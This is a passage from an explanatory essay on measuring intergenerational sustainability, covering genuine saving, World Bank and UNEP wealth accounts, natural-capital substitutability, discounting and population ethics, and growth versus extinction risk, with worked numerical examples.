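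Adding a term for technical progress to saving brings most of the slopes at 50 and 100 years close to 1. Each year's term is the discounted value of the productivity growth over the following 20 or 30 years that extra labour and capital do not explain. The term was worth about 2 percent of GDP in the late eighteenth century and 21 percent in the second half of the twentieth, more than genuine saving at its peak.

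Greasley and colleagues take this as support for including technical progress. It is good evidence that the theory describes how Britain grew, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast that growth. The augmented figure for 1900 includes productivity growth up to 1930, which a statistician in 1900 did not know. Anyone who calculates the figure today has to guess future productivity growth, which may well be the largest term.

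The 100-year results for consumption also rest on a single country and about 40 years of saving, because a century has to pass before anyone can check the prediction. The 100-year periods that follow consecutive years of saving overlap almost completely. Those after 1880 and 1881, for example, have 99 years in common. When Greasley and colleagues used only saving from 1870 to 1909 for every horizon, the slope for genuine saving was 1.06 at 100 years but −0.37 at 20 years. In those decades, higher saving was followed by smaller gains in consumption over the next 20 years.

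### Other countries with long records

Four of the same researchers and Matthias Blum extended the test to the United States and Germany in *Empirical Testing of Genuine Savings as an Indicator of Weak Sustainability* (Hanley, Oxley and colleagues, 2016). Using records for the three countries since 1870, they found a stable long-run relationship between saving and later well-being, in line with the basic theory. Later studies found much the same for Australia and Ireland, but not for Sweden. *Genuine Savings and Sustainability* (Hanley, Dupuy and McLaughlin, 2015), a survey of the field, calls the indicator's performance in predicting consumption "varying."

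*Tracing Sustainability in the Long Run* (McLaughlin, Ducoing and Oxley, 2023) collects historical estimates for 25 countries, some starting in 1850. It does not run the regression, but its figures show that GDP and saving can follow different paths. Between 1950 and 1990, Chile's genuine saving per person was negative on average because the country did not reinvest what it earned from copper. Australia also has a large mining sector, but it reinvested enough to keep its genuine saving positive.

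They also plotted genuine saving against GDP growth in four periods since 1870. Countries that saved more tended to grow faster in three of them, but not between the world wars. Some countries' GDP grew while their wealth shrank. The link between saving and the Human Development Index was weak in the nineteenth century and much stronger later. The only one of these results that bears directly on children's lives comes from an earlier study by Gnégé, which they cite. It found a weak positive relationship between genuine saving and changes in infant mortality and the index.

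McLaughlin, Ducoing and Oxley's estimate of past global saving depends on the price of carbon, and so on what future governments do about the climate. At $51 or $131 a tonne, global genuine saving was positive throughout the twentieth century except around the Great Depression and the Second World War. At $1,455, the price if nobody ever controls emissions, they conclude that 150 years of development rested on unsustainable practices.

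### An error of one percent

A country's saving must equal its investment at home and abroad, but statisticians measure the two separately. They calculate saving by subtracting consumption from national income, while they measure investment more directly. Suppose national income is 100 and recorded consumption is 80, so saving is 20. If wear and depletion come to 19, genuine saving is +1. If measured investment adds up to only 18, genuine saving calculated from investment is −1. The first figure would also be negative if consumption were just over 1 percent higher than recorded.

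McGrath, McLaughlin and Hanley (2025), in *Saving or Investing for the Future*, used World Bank and European Commission data for 33 countries to check how often such gaps between estimates matter. The gaps were generally larger than the whole adjustment for natural resources, and in several countries they were large enough to change the sign of the saving figure in at least one year. This weakens the 2008 finding that subtracting depletion is what makes saving figures useful, because errors in the rest of the calculation can be larger than the depletion.

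McGrath and colleagues therefore advise governments to look for saving that stays low for years, and not to treat zero as the line between safe and unsafe. The difference between +1 percent and −1 percent may well be measurement error, but a decade of figures close to zero is harder to explain that way.

### Measuring wealth itself

The World Bank now prefers to add up each country's assets directly and publishes the results every few years. The World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations* (2024) covers 151 countries from 1995 to 2020. Over that period, real GDP per person in the world rose by about 50 percent, and real wealth per person by about 21 percent. The assets behind the second figure changed very differently:

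| Asset | Share of world wealth in 2020 | Change per person, 1995 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Human capital | 60 percent | +9 percent |
| Produced capital, including urban land | 32 percent | +47 percent |
| Renewable natural capital, such as farmland, forests, fish and hydropower | 6 percent | down by more than 20 percent |
| Nonrenewable natural capital, such as oil and minerals | 2 percent | −2.5 percent |

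Multiplying each change by the asset's share gives a rough idea of where the per-person growth came from. Produced capital, such as buildings, machines and roads, contributed about 15 of the 21 points, and human capital contributed about 5.

GDP grew faster than wealth, so each unit of measured wealth produced about 24 percent more in 2020 than in 1995. Better technology could explain this, in which case later generations will keep the gain. But people may also have been using up things that the World Bank does not count, such as a stable climate. The Bank attributes the growth so far to rising productivity and to the replacement of scarce assets with more plentiful ones, and says that how long this growth can last is an open question.

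GDP and wealth per person both grew in most countries. But in 15 percent of countries, GDP per person rose while wealth per person fell, so a government that looked only at GDP growth would have missed the loss. In a few countries, including Jamaica and Zimbabwe, wealth grew but GDP did not. Population growth accounts for some of the poor results. In sub-Saharan Africa, produced capital grew by 129 percent over the 25 years but by only 17 percent per person.

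Nobody has yet shown that these wealth figures predict living standards better than genuine saving does. McGrath and colleagues point out that the Bank gave no empirical reason for preferring them, while other researchers have been testing genuine saving for twenty years. Direct estimates of wealth begin in the 1990s, too late for a test over more than one generation. The Bank's 2024 report was the first in the series to leave out genuine saving. Most countries' figures in its saving database now begin in 1990 or 1995 rather than 1970. McGrath and colleagues would keep both measures, with a full count of wealth every five or ten years and saving figures in between, much as countries combine a census with yearly records of births and deaths.

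### Quantities instead of prices

The 2024 edition also changed how the Bank separates real growth in wealth from rising prices. Earlier editions divided the money value of all assets by a general price index. The new one uses a volume index, which measures the quantities of assets, such as barrels of oil, tonnes of fish and numbers of workers, and weights the growth in each quantity by the asset's share of total wealth.

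Suppose a country has machines worth $8,000 and 100 barrels of oil worth $20 each, so its wealth is $10,000. A year later, it has the same machines but only 90 barrels, and the price of oil has risen to $40, so its wealth is $11,600. If prices in general have not changed, the old method shows an increase of 16 percent. The new method weights the 10 percent fall in oil by oil's average share of wealth over the two years, about 26 percent, so wealth falls by a little under 3 percent.

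The new method shows the depletion that the higher price had hidden, but it largely leaves out the real gain to an oil exporter, which Arrow and colleagues add to their estimates. It can also miss a loss of quality, because the Bank measures farmland by area and so counts a field with exhausted soil the same as a fertile one of equal size.

The 2021 edition found that wealth per person had fallen in 20 of 146 countries since 1995. In the 2024 edition, wealth per person fell or hardly changed in 27 of 151 countries. The two counts cover slightly different years and countries, and the second includes countries with little change, so the new method may explain only part of the difference.

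### The World Bank and the United Nations

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes its own wealth estimates in the *Inclusive Wealth Report*, most recently in 2023. They are based on the same theory as the World Bank's estimates but often differ from them. *Challenges of wealth-based sustainability metrics* (McLaughlin, Ducoing and Hanley, 2024) compares the Bank's 2021 edition with UNEP's 2018 report for the 128 countries in both. Between 1995 and 2014, wealth per person fell in 17 countries according to the Bank and in 44 according to UNEP. Differences in countries' growth in one set of figures explain only about 2 percent of the differences in the other.

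UNEP and World Bank estimates of wealth per person can differ widely, as they do for Qatar. UNEP found a fall of 4.72 percent a year, the worst result in its list, while the Bank found a rise of 3.51 percent a year. Over 19 years, those rates would mean a fall of about 60 percent or a near doubling. Together, the reports don't show whether Qatar's next generation will inherit more or less.

The differences come from how each institution measures the same kinds of assets. The table also shows genuine saving, which the Bank calculates from the national accounts:

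| | World Bank's wealth estimate (2021) | UNEP's wealth estimate (2018) | Genuine saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human capital | Expected lifetime earnings of people who work | The population's schooling and what it adds to earnings | This year's spending on education |
| Oil, gas and minerals | Expected future earnings, discounted | Quantity, at a fixed average price | The value of what the country extracted this year |
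| Foreign assets and debts | Included | Left out of the main estimate | Included in saving |
| Technical progress | Left out | A separate adjustment | Left out |
| Carbon damage | Only through its effects on other assets | A separate adjustment | Subtracted |

Fixed prices probably explain part of the gap for Qatar, because under UNEP's method a higher gas price cannot make up for gas that the country has sold. The Bank's new volume index is closer to UNEP's method on this point, but the two still value skills, the largest asset, differently. Tokimatsu and Yasuoka still found large gaps in a 2025 comparison, which McGrath and colleagues cite.

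National statisticians disagreed about GDP in much the same way until they agreed on common rules. McLaughlin, Ducoing and Hanley want a similar standard for wealth. They note that many countries have growth rates close to zero, so the estimates may not be precise enough to show whether their wealth is growing or shrinking. The direction of the change matters most to governments, and the two institutions disagree about it for many countries.

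### What lifetime earnings leave out about children

The World Bank values human capital by the lifetime-income method, which the economists Dale Jorgenson and Barbara Fraumeni developed. The idea is to treat a worker like a machine that will bring in money for years, and to ask what that money is worth today. If a worker of age *a* earns *w* a year when employed, has a chance *e* of being employed and a chance *s* of surviving to the next year, the value of the worker's human capital is

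*V*(*a*) = *e* × *w* + *s* × *V*(*a* + 1) / (1 + *r*)

where *r* is the discount rate. Statisticians start from the last year of working life and calculate backwards. They do this for groups of people of the same age, sex and education, and multiply by the number of people in each group. The World Bank's *Reproducibility package for The Changing Wealth of Nations 2024* (2024) lists the data it uses, which include earnings, employment, school enrolment and survival rates.

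A 25-year-old who will earn $20,000 a year until the age of 65 has human capital of about $412,000 at a discount rate of 4 percent, ignoring unemployment and early death. A 45-year-old on the same pay has about $283,000, because they have 20 fewer years left to work. The Bank counts only people in the labour force, so a child's skills add nothing to measured national wealth until the child starts work.

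Better teaching in primary schools cannot raise measured wealth for about a decade, and even then it will do so only if the measure of skills captures the improvement. To estimate real growth in human capital, the World Bank multiplies the number of workers by an index of skills from the Penn World Tables, which is based on years of schooling. Pupils who learn less in the same number of years at school, as the fall in PISA scores suggests is happening, would count the same as before. The Bank has also calculated a version that adjusts for the quality of education.

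Children count in the population, however, and this distorts wealth per person. Suppose a country has 60 workers with human capital of 200 each and 40 children. Total human capital is 12,000, or 120 per person. If ten more babies are born, the figure per person falls to 109, although nobody has lost any skills. If ten of the original children instead grow up and take jobs, and nobody retires, it rises to 140, although the new workers have learned nothing that year. A child's death raises the figure slightly, because the population falls and human capital stays the same.

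Like GDP, the method also leaves out care at home. The Bank attributes part of the growth in wealth since 1995 to the rising number of women in paid work, but subtracts nothing for any care their children lose. Women account for 37 percent of the world's human capital by this method, and 15 percent in South Asia. These shares are low partly because women face barriers to paid work, and partly because the method leaves out the hours mothers spend raising the next generation of workers.

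Genuine saving reflects changes in children's schooling sooner than the Bank's wealth figure does, because it counts education spending in the year it takes place. Greasley and colleagues note that spending is a poor measure of skills, and that early work on Britain put human capital far higher when researchers valued it by lifetime earnings. But if a government halved its primary school budget, genuine saving would fall the same year, while the Bank's wealth figure would not begin to change until the pupils were old enough to work.

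## Whether other assets can replace lost nature

The World Bank estimates that between 1995 and 2020, low-income countries lost nearly half of their renewable natural capital per person and 60 percent of their oil, minerals and other nonrenewable assets, while their produced capital per person grew by 143 percent. Whether children there will be better off depends on how well roads, machines and skills can replace the lost forests, soil and fish. Growth in total wealth per person benefits later generations if these assets are good replacements, but if they aren't, the total can rise while later generations' prospects get worse.

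### Weak and strong sustainability

Development is weakly sustainable if the total value of a country's assets per person does not fall, whatever happens to any single asset. The idea rests on the work of Robert Solow and John Hartwick. Investing oil revenue in machines, as Hartwick's rule requires, helps later generations only if machines can replace the oil. *The Entropy Law and the impossibility of perpetual economic growth* (2013) quotes the expectation behind this view, that there is "quite a lot of substitutability" between exhaustible resources and renewable or reproducible ones. It objects that Solow's model would let man-made devices replace the services of any ecosystem, however large.

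Strong sustainability requires a country to keep at least some natural assets intact, because nothing else can replace them. The ecological economist Herman Daly argued that nature and machines are mostly complements, so each is of little use without the other. Extra fishing boats, for example, catch nothing if there are no fish left. Daly proposed physical limits instead of a money total. Under these limits, a country would harvest fish and timber no faster than they grow back, emit waste no faster than nature can absorb it, and use up oil and minerals no faster than renewable substitutes become available.

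In *Weak versus Strong Sustainability*, Eric Neumayer concluded that science cannot prove either position in general, but he saw a good case for protecting nature's basic life-support functions, such as a stable climate. Hardly anyone defends strong sustainability in its most literal form, which would forbid ploughing a meadow or burning a ton of coal. The practical dispute is about which natural assets have no good replacement and how much of each people need.

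### What happens when nature halves

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. If energy becomes 10 percent dearer relative to machines, and firms respond by using 5 percent more machines per unit of energy, the elasticity is 0.5. A common formula for the output *Y* that a country gets from produced capital *K* and natural capital *N*, with equal weights, is

*Y* = (½*K*^*r* + ½*N*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = 1 − 1/*σ*

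and *σ* is the elasticity. (If *σ* is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *N*.) Let *K* and *N* both start at 1, so that output is also 1. The country then loses half or three quarters of its natural capital and has to build enough produced capital to keep output at 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Extra produced capital after losing half of nature | Extra produced capital after losing three quarters |
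|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 50 percent | 75 percent |
| 2 | 67 percent | 125 percent |
| 1 | 100 percent | 300 percent |
| 0.7 | 169 percent | about 4,800 percent |
| 0.5 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

If the elasticity of substitution between machines (*K*) and nature (*N*) is 0.5, and both start at 1, output is 2/(1/*K* + 1/*N*). When half of nature is lost, 1/*N* rises to 2, so output can return to 1 only if 1/*K* is zero, which no finite stock of machines achieves. A hundredfold increase in machines would bring output back to 99.5 percent of its old level. If three quarters of nature were lost, no number of machines could raise output above half its old level.

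In the same example, a rise in total wealth can hide a fall in output. At the start, one more unit of machines adds as much to output as one more unit of nature, so the two have the same price. Suppose *K* rises to 1.6 while *N* falls to 0.5. At the starting prices, total wealth rises by 5 percent, from 2 to 2.1. Output also rises by 5 percent if the two are perfect substitutes, but it falls by 11 percent if the elasticity is 1 and by 24 percent if it is 0.5.

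Adding up assets can measure the loss of nature correctly if nature's price rises in line with its scarcity. A volume index like the World Bank's would then fall by 11 percent at an elasticity of 1, the same as output. The total is misleading when the price stays low while nature runs out, which is likely for anything that nobody owns or sells.

### Energy, land and forests

*Is Natural Capital Really Substitutable?* (Cohen, Hepburn and Teytelboym, 2018) reviews attempts to measure the elasticity of substitution in production. In the 1970s economists could not agree whether machines and energy were substitutes, partly because their measure varied widely when energy made up a small share of costs. Later researchers measured how the ratio of machines to energy responds to price, and by that measure the two were substitutes in 144 of 148 earlier estimates. But "substitutes" here means only that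 the elasticity is above zero. It is often below 1, where replacing a large loss becomes very expensive.

Cohen and colleagues give nine reasons to distrust most of the estimates. For example, many studies use national totals, so a country that makes less steel and more software can look as if it had replaced energy with machines. The results they trust most, from Canadian industry between 1961 and 2003, range from 0.13 to 0.69 for metals and from 0.16 to 0.53 for cement, including margins of error. *How substitutable is natural capital?* (Markandya and Galinato, 2007) gives a higher estimate of 1.14 for land, but it compares 67 countries that differ in many other ways.

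Replacement is easier for a whole economy than for a single industrial plant. A coal-fired power station can't run without coal, but a country can build wind farms instead. Cohen and colleagues cite research on 26 countries by Papageorgiou, Saam and Schulte, who found that clean energy replaces dirty energy fairly well. This is encouraging for the climate, but it is about one energy source replacing another, not machines replacing energy.

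Because the estimates were so weak, Cohen and colleagues also looked at engineering studies. Makers of paper, steel and cement in rich countries had cut their energy use per ton by about 1 to 1.5 percent a year, yet industry's total energy use rose by 79 percent between 1973 and 2014. Yields of the main crops were growing by 0.9 to 1.6 percent a year, but doubling harvests by 2050 on existing land would take 2.4 percent. They concluded that substitutability is probably low to moderate. That conclusion partly reflects demand, however, because even if machines replace energy well, energy use will rise if people buy enough extra steel.

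Other studies have found that natural and other assets can depend on each other. Rouhi Rad, Adamowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Complementarity (Not Substitution) between Natural and Produced Capital*, found this in the expansion of the Panama Canal, whose locks fill with fresh water from nearby lakes. In a study for the World Bank's 2024 report, Damania and colleagues matched maps of deforestation with data on the health of 700,000 children in 46 countries. Where people had cleared forest upstream, more children under five downstream had diarrhoea, and early exposure to deforestation was also associated with stunting. Clearing forests to pay for schools may therefore harm the health of the children who attend them.

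### What people would accept in place of nature

People also value nature directly, as when they walk in a wood or breathe clean air, so economists estimate a separate elasticity of substitution between nature and the things people buy. They infer it from surveys that ask, for example, how much people would pay to protect a wood. If people with 10 percent more income would pay 6 percent more, the income elasticity is 0.6, and in the standard model the elasticity of substitution is its inverse, 1/0.6, or about 1.7. This works because richer people have more goods for the same amount of nature. If goods could replace nature perfectly, everyone would value the wood at the same number of goods, however rich they were. The faster its value rises with income, the less well goods can replace it.

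In *Relative Prices and Climate Policy*, Drupp and Hänsel (2021) examined how limits on replacing nature with other goods affect a well-known model of climate and the economy. From 40 studies, they derived an average elasticity of substitution of about 1.3 for goods without a market, including health and culture, and about 1.75 for environmental goods alone. Theorists had typically assumed about 0.7. Drupp and Hänsel used 0.9, which raised the estimated damage from a ton of carbon dioxide by more than 50 percent compared with a model in which goods replace nature perfectly.

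A much larger set of studies has since supported the higher figures. Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2023), in *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay*, used 735 estimates from 396 studies in 74 countries and put the elasticity of substitution at 1.7, with a range of 1.4 to 2.2. The World Bank's report relied on an earlier version of their work, which gave 1.3. The revision has a modest effect. In the formula above, with well-being in place of output, making up for the loss of half of nature takes 82 percent more goods at 1.3 and 71 percent more at 1.7.

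These figures are more hopeful than those from industry, but they describe small losses. Drupp and colleagues used the smallest change whenever a survey asked about several. The answers also show what today's adults think a wood is worth, which may be a poor guide to what people in 2080 would lose without it.

### Nature's share of national wealth

Even if the elasticity is 1.7, nature should become more valuable relative to goods as goods multiply and nature shrinks. In the standard model, its relative price rises each year by the income elasticity times the gap between the growth rates of goods and nature. Drupp and colleagues estimate the rise at about 1.7 percent a year, which would make a unit of nature worth 5.4 times as many goods after a century. The World Bank's 2021 accounts kept the value of a hectare of forest constant. Allowing for the rise would add about 40 percent to the value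 of what forests provide apart from timber.

For its 2024 report, the World Bank used a simpler correction. It normally discounts the future benefits of every asset at 4 percent a year, but for renewable natural assets it used 2 percent, which has much the same effect as letting their price rise by 2 percent a year. It adjusted the rate further for assets that were shrinking. A forest that yields $100 a year for a century is worth about $2,450 at 4 percent and $4,310 at 2 percent.

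With this correction, renewable nature's share of world wealth in 2020 doubled to about 12 percent, and the growth in wealth per person since 1995 fell from 21.4 to 17.7 percent. A similar correction could turn growth into decline in countries whose wealth is barely growing. The World Bank's *Revisiting comprehensive wealth* calls the estimates experimental, and the main accounts do not include them. The correction also stops well short of strong sustainability, because even with nature's higher value, enough new machines can still outweigh any loss of it.

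### Past shortages and thresholds

Optimists point out that similar warnings have been wrong before. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons feared that coal would run out, and in 1972 *The Limits to Growth* projected shortages of many minerals. The World Bank accepts that such pessimism has been unwarranted, because markets, rising productivity and the switch to more plentiful materials offset the scarcity. Replacement can also get easier over time. In the Canadian industries, some elasticities of substitution rose as much as threefold between the 1960s and the early 2000s.

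But we can learn little about thresholds from how easily people have replaced natural resources in the past. Suppose fishing reduces a lake's stock from 100 tonnes to 50 over several decades. The villagers make up for the smaller catch with a fish farm, and an economist who studies them concludes that farms replace lakes well. If the stock cannot renew itself below 40 tonnes, losing another 11 tonnes will eventually lead to the loss of all 50, and no one could have predicted this from the economist's data. Coal also had owners, who charged more when it was scarce and so gave buyers a reason to look for alternatives, but no one owns the fish in the open sea or a stable climate, so no owner raises the price as they become scarce.

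Drupp and Hänsel included in their model a minimum amount of nature that no quantity of goods can replace. Including it hardly changed their results, but only because the model assumes a world government that manages the climate well enough that nature never falls close to the minimum.

Earth scientists have tried to estimate safe limits, called planetary boundaries, for nine processes, including climate change, biodiversity loss and freshwater use. Richardson and colleagues, whom the World Bank cites, found in 2023 that humanity had crossed six of these boundaries. Crossing a boundary raises the risk of irreversible damage but does not mean that a collapse has begun, and the count can't be converted into an elasticity. Still, six crossed boundaries are a good reason to distrust elasticities estimated from decades when people put less pressure on nature.

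Partha Dasgupta made limits of this kind central to *The Economics of Biodiversity* (2021), a report for the British Treasury known as the Dasgupta Review. By its figures, produced capital per person doubled worldwide between 1992 and 2014 and human capital per person grew by about 13 percent, while natural capital per person fell by almost 40 percent. Dasgupta argued that people can keep drawing on nature only if

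*N* × *y* / *α* ≤ *G*(*S*)

where *N* here is the number of people, *y* is output per person, *α* is the output they get from each unit of nature, and *G*(*S*) is how much the remaining stock of nature, *S*, regenerates in a year. The review put humanity's demand at about 1.6 times what nature regenerates. If total output grows by 3 percent a year and *α* by 1 percent, demand grows by another 2 percent a year.

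Dasgupta holds that *α* can't rise forever, because people can't make things out of nothing, and that output therefore can't rise forever either. In the models Oulton cited, by contrast, better technology allows endless growth. Dasgupta still adds up assets, but values them at shadow prices that rise steeply near a threshold.

### The "sustainability mirage"

The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP uses the term "sustainability mirage" for cases in which growing economic or human capital hides damage to nature. To prevent this, the group's dashboard tracks emissions and biodiversity separately.

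Statisticians who want a single index can instead use a formula that limits how far a high score on one indicator makes up for a low score on another. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) gives the example of one country that scores 0.5 on each of two indicators and another that scores 1.0 and 0. An ordinary average gives both countries 0.5, but a geometric average, the square root of the product of the two scores, gives the first 0.5 and the second 0.

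Separate indicators for natural assets keep gains in other assets from hiding the loss of nature, but they don't tell a minister whether a particular wetland is worth losing for a hospital. A shadow price can help with that decision if the wetland is one of many and far from collapse. When the climate or a fish stock is near a threshold, a fixed limit on emissions or catch is safer, because nobody can estimate the shadow price well enough.

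### Trust and institutions

The same doubt applies to assets that wealth totals leave out. The World Bank's accounts do not include trust between people or honest courts, so the decay of either does not directly lower measured wealth. The expert group counts social and institutional capital separately, but there is much less evidence on how well other assets can replace these than there is for energy or forests.

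Money can make up for some lost trust. A farm shop that can no longer rely on customers to leave coins in a box can hire a cashier, and firms that distrust each other can pay lawyers to write longer contracts. Both are defensive spending. But contracts help only if judges are honest, which suggests that other assets replace institutions poorly. Still, a country can rebuild its courts and, more slowly, its people's trust, but it can't bring back an extinct species.

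From 1995 to 2020, average wealth per person rose from $15,650 to about $15,970 in countries that the World Bank classes as fragile or affected by conflict, and from $103,000 to $128,000 in the rest of the world. This fits the idea that roads and schools are worth little without working institutions. But war also destroys roads and schools directly, and poverty makes war more likely, so the figures don't show how far other assets could make up for bad government.

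## Discounting, population size and the risk of catastrophe

A government with a wealth account that correctly priced every forest, skill and honest court would still know little about the lives of people born centuries from now. Those prices depend on assumptions about discounting, population and the risk of catastrophe, which GDP leaves out.

### Ramsey's rule

At a discount rate of 4 percent a year, a $100 benefit a century from now counts as $1.80 today, while at 1.4 percent it counts as $25. The share that remains after a century is *e*^(−100*r*), where *r* is the discount rate. A sea wall that costs $10 million now and prevents $100 million of flood damage in 100 years is therefore worth building at 1.4 percent but not at 4 percent.

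The usual formula for the rate goes back to the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*. In modern notation it is

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *δ* is the rate at which people mark down later well-being simply because it is later, and *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The number *η* measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If *η* is 1, a dollar adds half as much to the well-being of someone twice as rich, and if *η* is 2, a quarter as much.

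The rule follows from comparing a dollar spent now with a dollar saved at interest rate *r*. Next year the saver has 1 + *r* dollars. But people are then richer by a fraction *g*, so each dollar adds less well-being, by a fraction of about *ηg*, and impatience reduces its value by another *δ*. Saving more is worthwhile as long as *r* is higher than *δ* + *ηg*, so a society that saves the right amount increases its saving until the two are equal.

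The choice between 1.4 and 4 percent was central to a dispute over climate change. In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern set *δ* at 0.1 percent, *η* at 1 and *g* at 1.3 percent, which gives 1.4 percent. The economist William Nordhaus preferred a *δ* of 1.5 percent and an *η* of 2, which gives 4.1 percent with the same *g*. Stern wanted deep cuts in emissions immediately, while Nordhaus favoured a modest start and tighter limits later.

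Nordhaus argued that the discount rate should match what investments earn. If money earns 5 percent elsewhere, investing it would leave later generations better off than spending it on a climate project that earns 2 percent, but only if somebody does invest the money and pass it on. The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated this in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* with a policy that causes genetic deformities. A government that plans to compensate the victims can set aside less for a child born in twenty years than for one born next year, because the money earns interest in the meantime. If the government will never pay, the later deformity matters just as much as the earlier one.

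The *ηg* part also depends on a forecast that later people will be richer, which governments usually base on GDP. Suppose climate damage instead shrinks consumption by 0.5 percent a year. With Stern's other numbers, *r* is then 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 percent, and a $100 benefit in a century counts as about $149 today. If GDP growth overstates how rich later generations will be, a government that relies on it will give them too little weight.

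### Whether to discount well-being itself

Most of the moral argument is about *δ*. Ramsey assumed that it was zero, because discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination." In his illustration, a *δ* of zero would require a family with an income of £500 to save about £300 of it, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. Later in the paper, he considered a *δ* of about ¾ percent, which halves the weight of well-being with each century.

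Ramsey had been willing to discount the future in an earlier private talk to a Cambridge discussion society, where he said that the present value of the world's eventual death, at compound discount, was almost nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023), the economist Ken-Ichi Akao explains the difference by saying that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate, while the paper concerned the rate for public decisions.

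Parfit thought that no discount rate on well-being could be justified. At 5 percent a year, one death next year outweighs about 300 million deaths in 400 years. (Parfit wrote a billion, which would take about 425 years.) Defenders of discounting often reply that distant events are less certain. Parfit answered that we should then discount events only to the extent that they are uncertain. Some predictions become more likely over time, such as that a buried container of nuclear waste will have leaked.

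A better reason to discount is that otherwise the present generation would have to save heavily for later ones. A small benefit that lasts forever, undiscounted, eventually adds up to more than any sacrifice today. Parfit accepted that no generation has to give up more than a certain amount for later ones, but he thought we should state this as a limit on sacrifice instead of discounting. Suppose that for the same money we could prevent either a small disaster soon or a large one in 300 years. Preventing the large one requires no extra sacrifice, yet discounting would lead us to prevent the small one.

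Parents also seem entitled to care more about their own children than about strangers, and perhaps more about grandchildren than about remote descendants. Parfit accepted this but doubted that such concern should keep shrinking, since we have no reason to care less about the sixteenth generation than about the fifteenth. He also did not think it could justify serious harm. A government may favour its own citizens in many ways, but it may not move nuclear tests to the Indian Ocean, where the fallout would kill foreigners instead. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that moral philosophers broadly agree on a *δ* of zero partly because they have neglected such personal reasons.

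Tyler Cowen, who wrote against the discount rate with Parfit in 1992, notes that many economists think people's love for their children and grandchildren largely solves the problem. Such love may be enough for passing on a house or a savings account, but it works much less well for the climate, because no family can leave a stable climate to its own descendants alone.

Governments do not discount the future consistently. In a lecture on discounting, Arrow pointed out that even a modest rate gives virtually no weight to deaths more than a few hundred years away. Yet official statements on nuclear waste require the chance of a rupture over the next ten thousand years to be very small, which makes sense only if governments hardly discount at all.

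### Total output, average income and total well-being

GDP and well-being can also rank futures differently when their populations differ. The table compares three invented futures for a country in 2100. Within each, everyone has the same income. A person's well-being is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their annual income to $2,000, so a life on $2,000 a year counts as zero.

| Future | People | GDP per person | Total GDP | Average well-being | Total well-being |
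|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 million | $100,000 | $5.0 trillion | 3.9 | 196 million |
| Middle | 100 million | $60,000 | $6.0 trillion | 3.4 | 340 million |
| Large | 200 million | $24,000 | $4.8 trillion | 2.5 | 497 million |

GDP per person is highest in the small country, total GDP in the middle one, and total well-being in the large one. The last result depends on which income counts as zero well-being. If it were $10,000 instead, total well-being would be 115 million in the small country, 179 million in the middle one and 175 million in the large one, so the middle country would come first.

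On the average view, the best future is the one with the highest well-being per person, so the small country ranks higher. Ranking by GDP per person usually gives the same result, at least when income is evenly shared. But the average view has the strange consequence that if everyone's life were full of suffering, with well-being of −10 each, adding more people at −9 would be an improvement because it would raise the average.

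On the total view, the best future has the largest sum of well-being. This view avoids that result, but it implies that 1.1 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, with a well-being of 1 each, would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives, at 100 each, because the totals are 1.1 trillion and 1 trillion. Many people find this hard to accept. Parfit named it the Repugnant Conclusion, and philosophers have not agreed on a theory that avoids both problems without creating new ones.

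The two views also differ on discounting, because population growth offsets it on the total view but not on the average view. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, each year has 1 percent more people to count than the year before, which cancels a *δ* of 1 percent on the total view.

### Faster growth compared with survival

GDP measures what a country produced, and leaves out the risks it took along the way. American GDP grew by about 6 percent in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy put the chance that the Soviet Union would go to war at between one in three and even. The growth figure does not reflect that danger, though it would have reflected a war.

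Suppose some risky technologies would add 0.1 percentage points to growth every year for a century, but also bring a 0.1 percent chance of human extinction each year. After 100 years, income would be about 10 percent higher, and the chance that anyone was still alive would be about 90 percent. Multiplying the two gives 1.105 × 0.905 = 1.00, so a forecaster who cared only about expected GDP would be indifferent to whether the technologies were adopted.

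That calculation assumes that an extra dollar is worth as much to the rich as to the poor. With logarithmic utility, which is the case where *η* is 1, a year of life is worth

*u* = 6 + ln *c*

where *c* is consumption per person compared with today's. The 6 comes from the economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, who puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes. If consumption would have grown by 2 percent a year anyway, the position after a century is as follows.

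| | Without the technologies | With the technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person (today = 1) | 7.4 | 8.2 |
| Well-being per person, if humanity survives | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Chance of survival | 100 percent | 90.5 percent |
| Expected well-being | 8.0 | 7.3 |

The extra growth adds 0.1 to well-being, while the risk takes away almost 0.8. Discounting does not make the growth worth the risk, because the loss is six to eight times the gain at every date and discounting reduces both by the same proportion. On these numbers, a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 percent is worth taking only if it adds at least 0.6 percentage points to growth.

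The result rests on several assumptions:

- Population stays constant, and everyone consumes the same amount.
- A year that nobody lives counts as zero, and the lives that extinction prevents count as a loss.
- There is no other risk of extinction, and both the extra growth and the extra risk stop after 100 years.
- People's choices about small risks to their own lives are a fair guide to the value of a year of life.

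The second assumption is the most contested. Someone who thinks that only people who will exist anyway can be harmed would count an extinction in 80 years as a loss to those alive at the time, but not to the generations who would have followed. The 0.1 percent figure is not extreme. Stern chose a *δ* of 0.1 percent to allow for this same risk, that humanity will not be there to receive the benefits, and not because he thought later people mattered less.

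### Changes that last

The case for putting survival first is much stronger if the future is very long. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) estimates that the stars in our part of the universe could support about 10²³ people at a time, even if all were biological humans. Each second of delay in settling those stars would then mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives, which seems to support the fastest possible growth.

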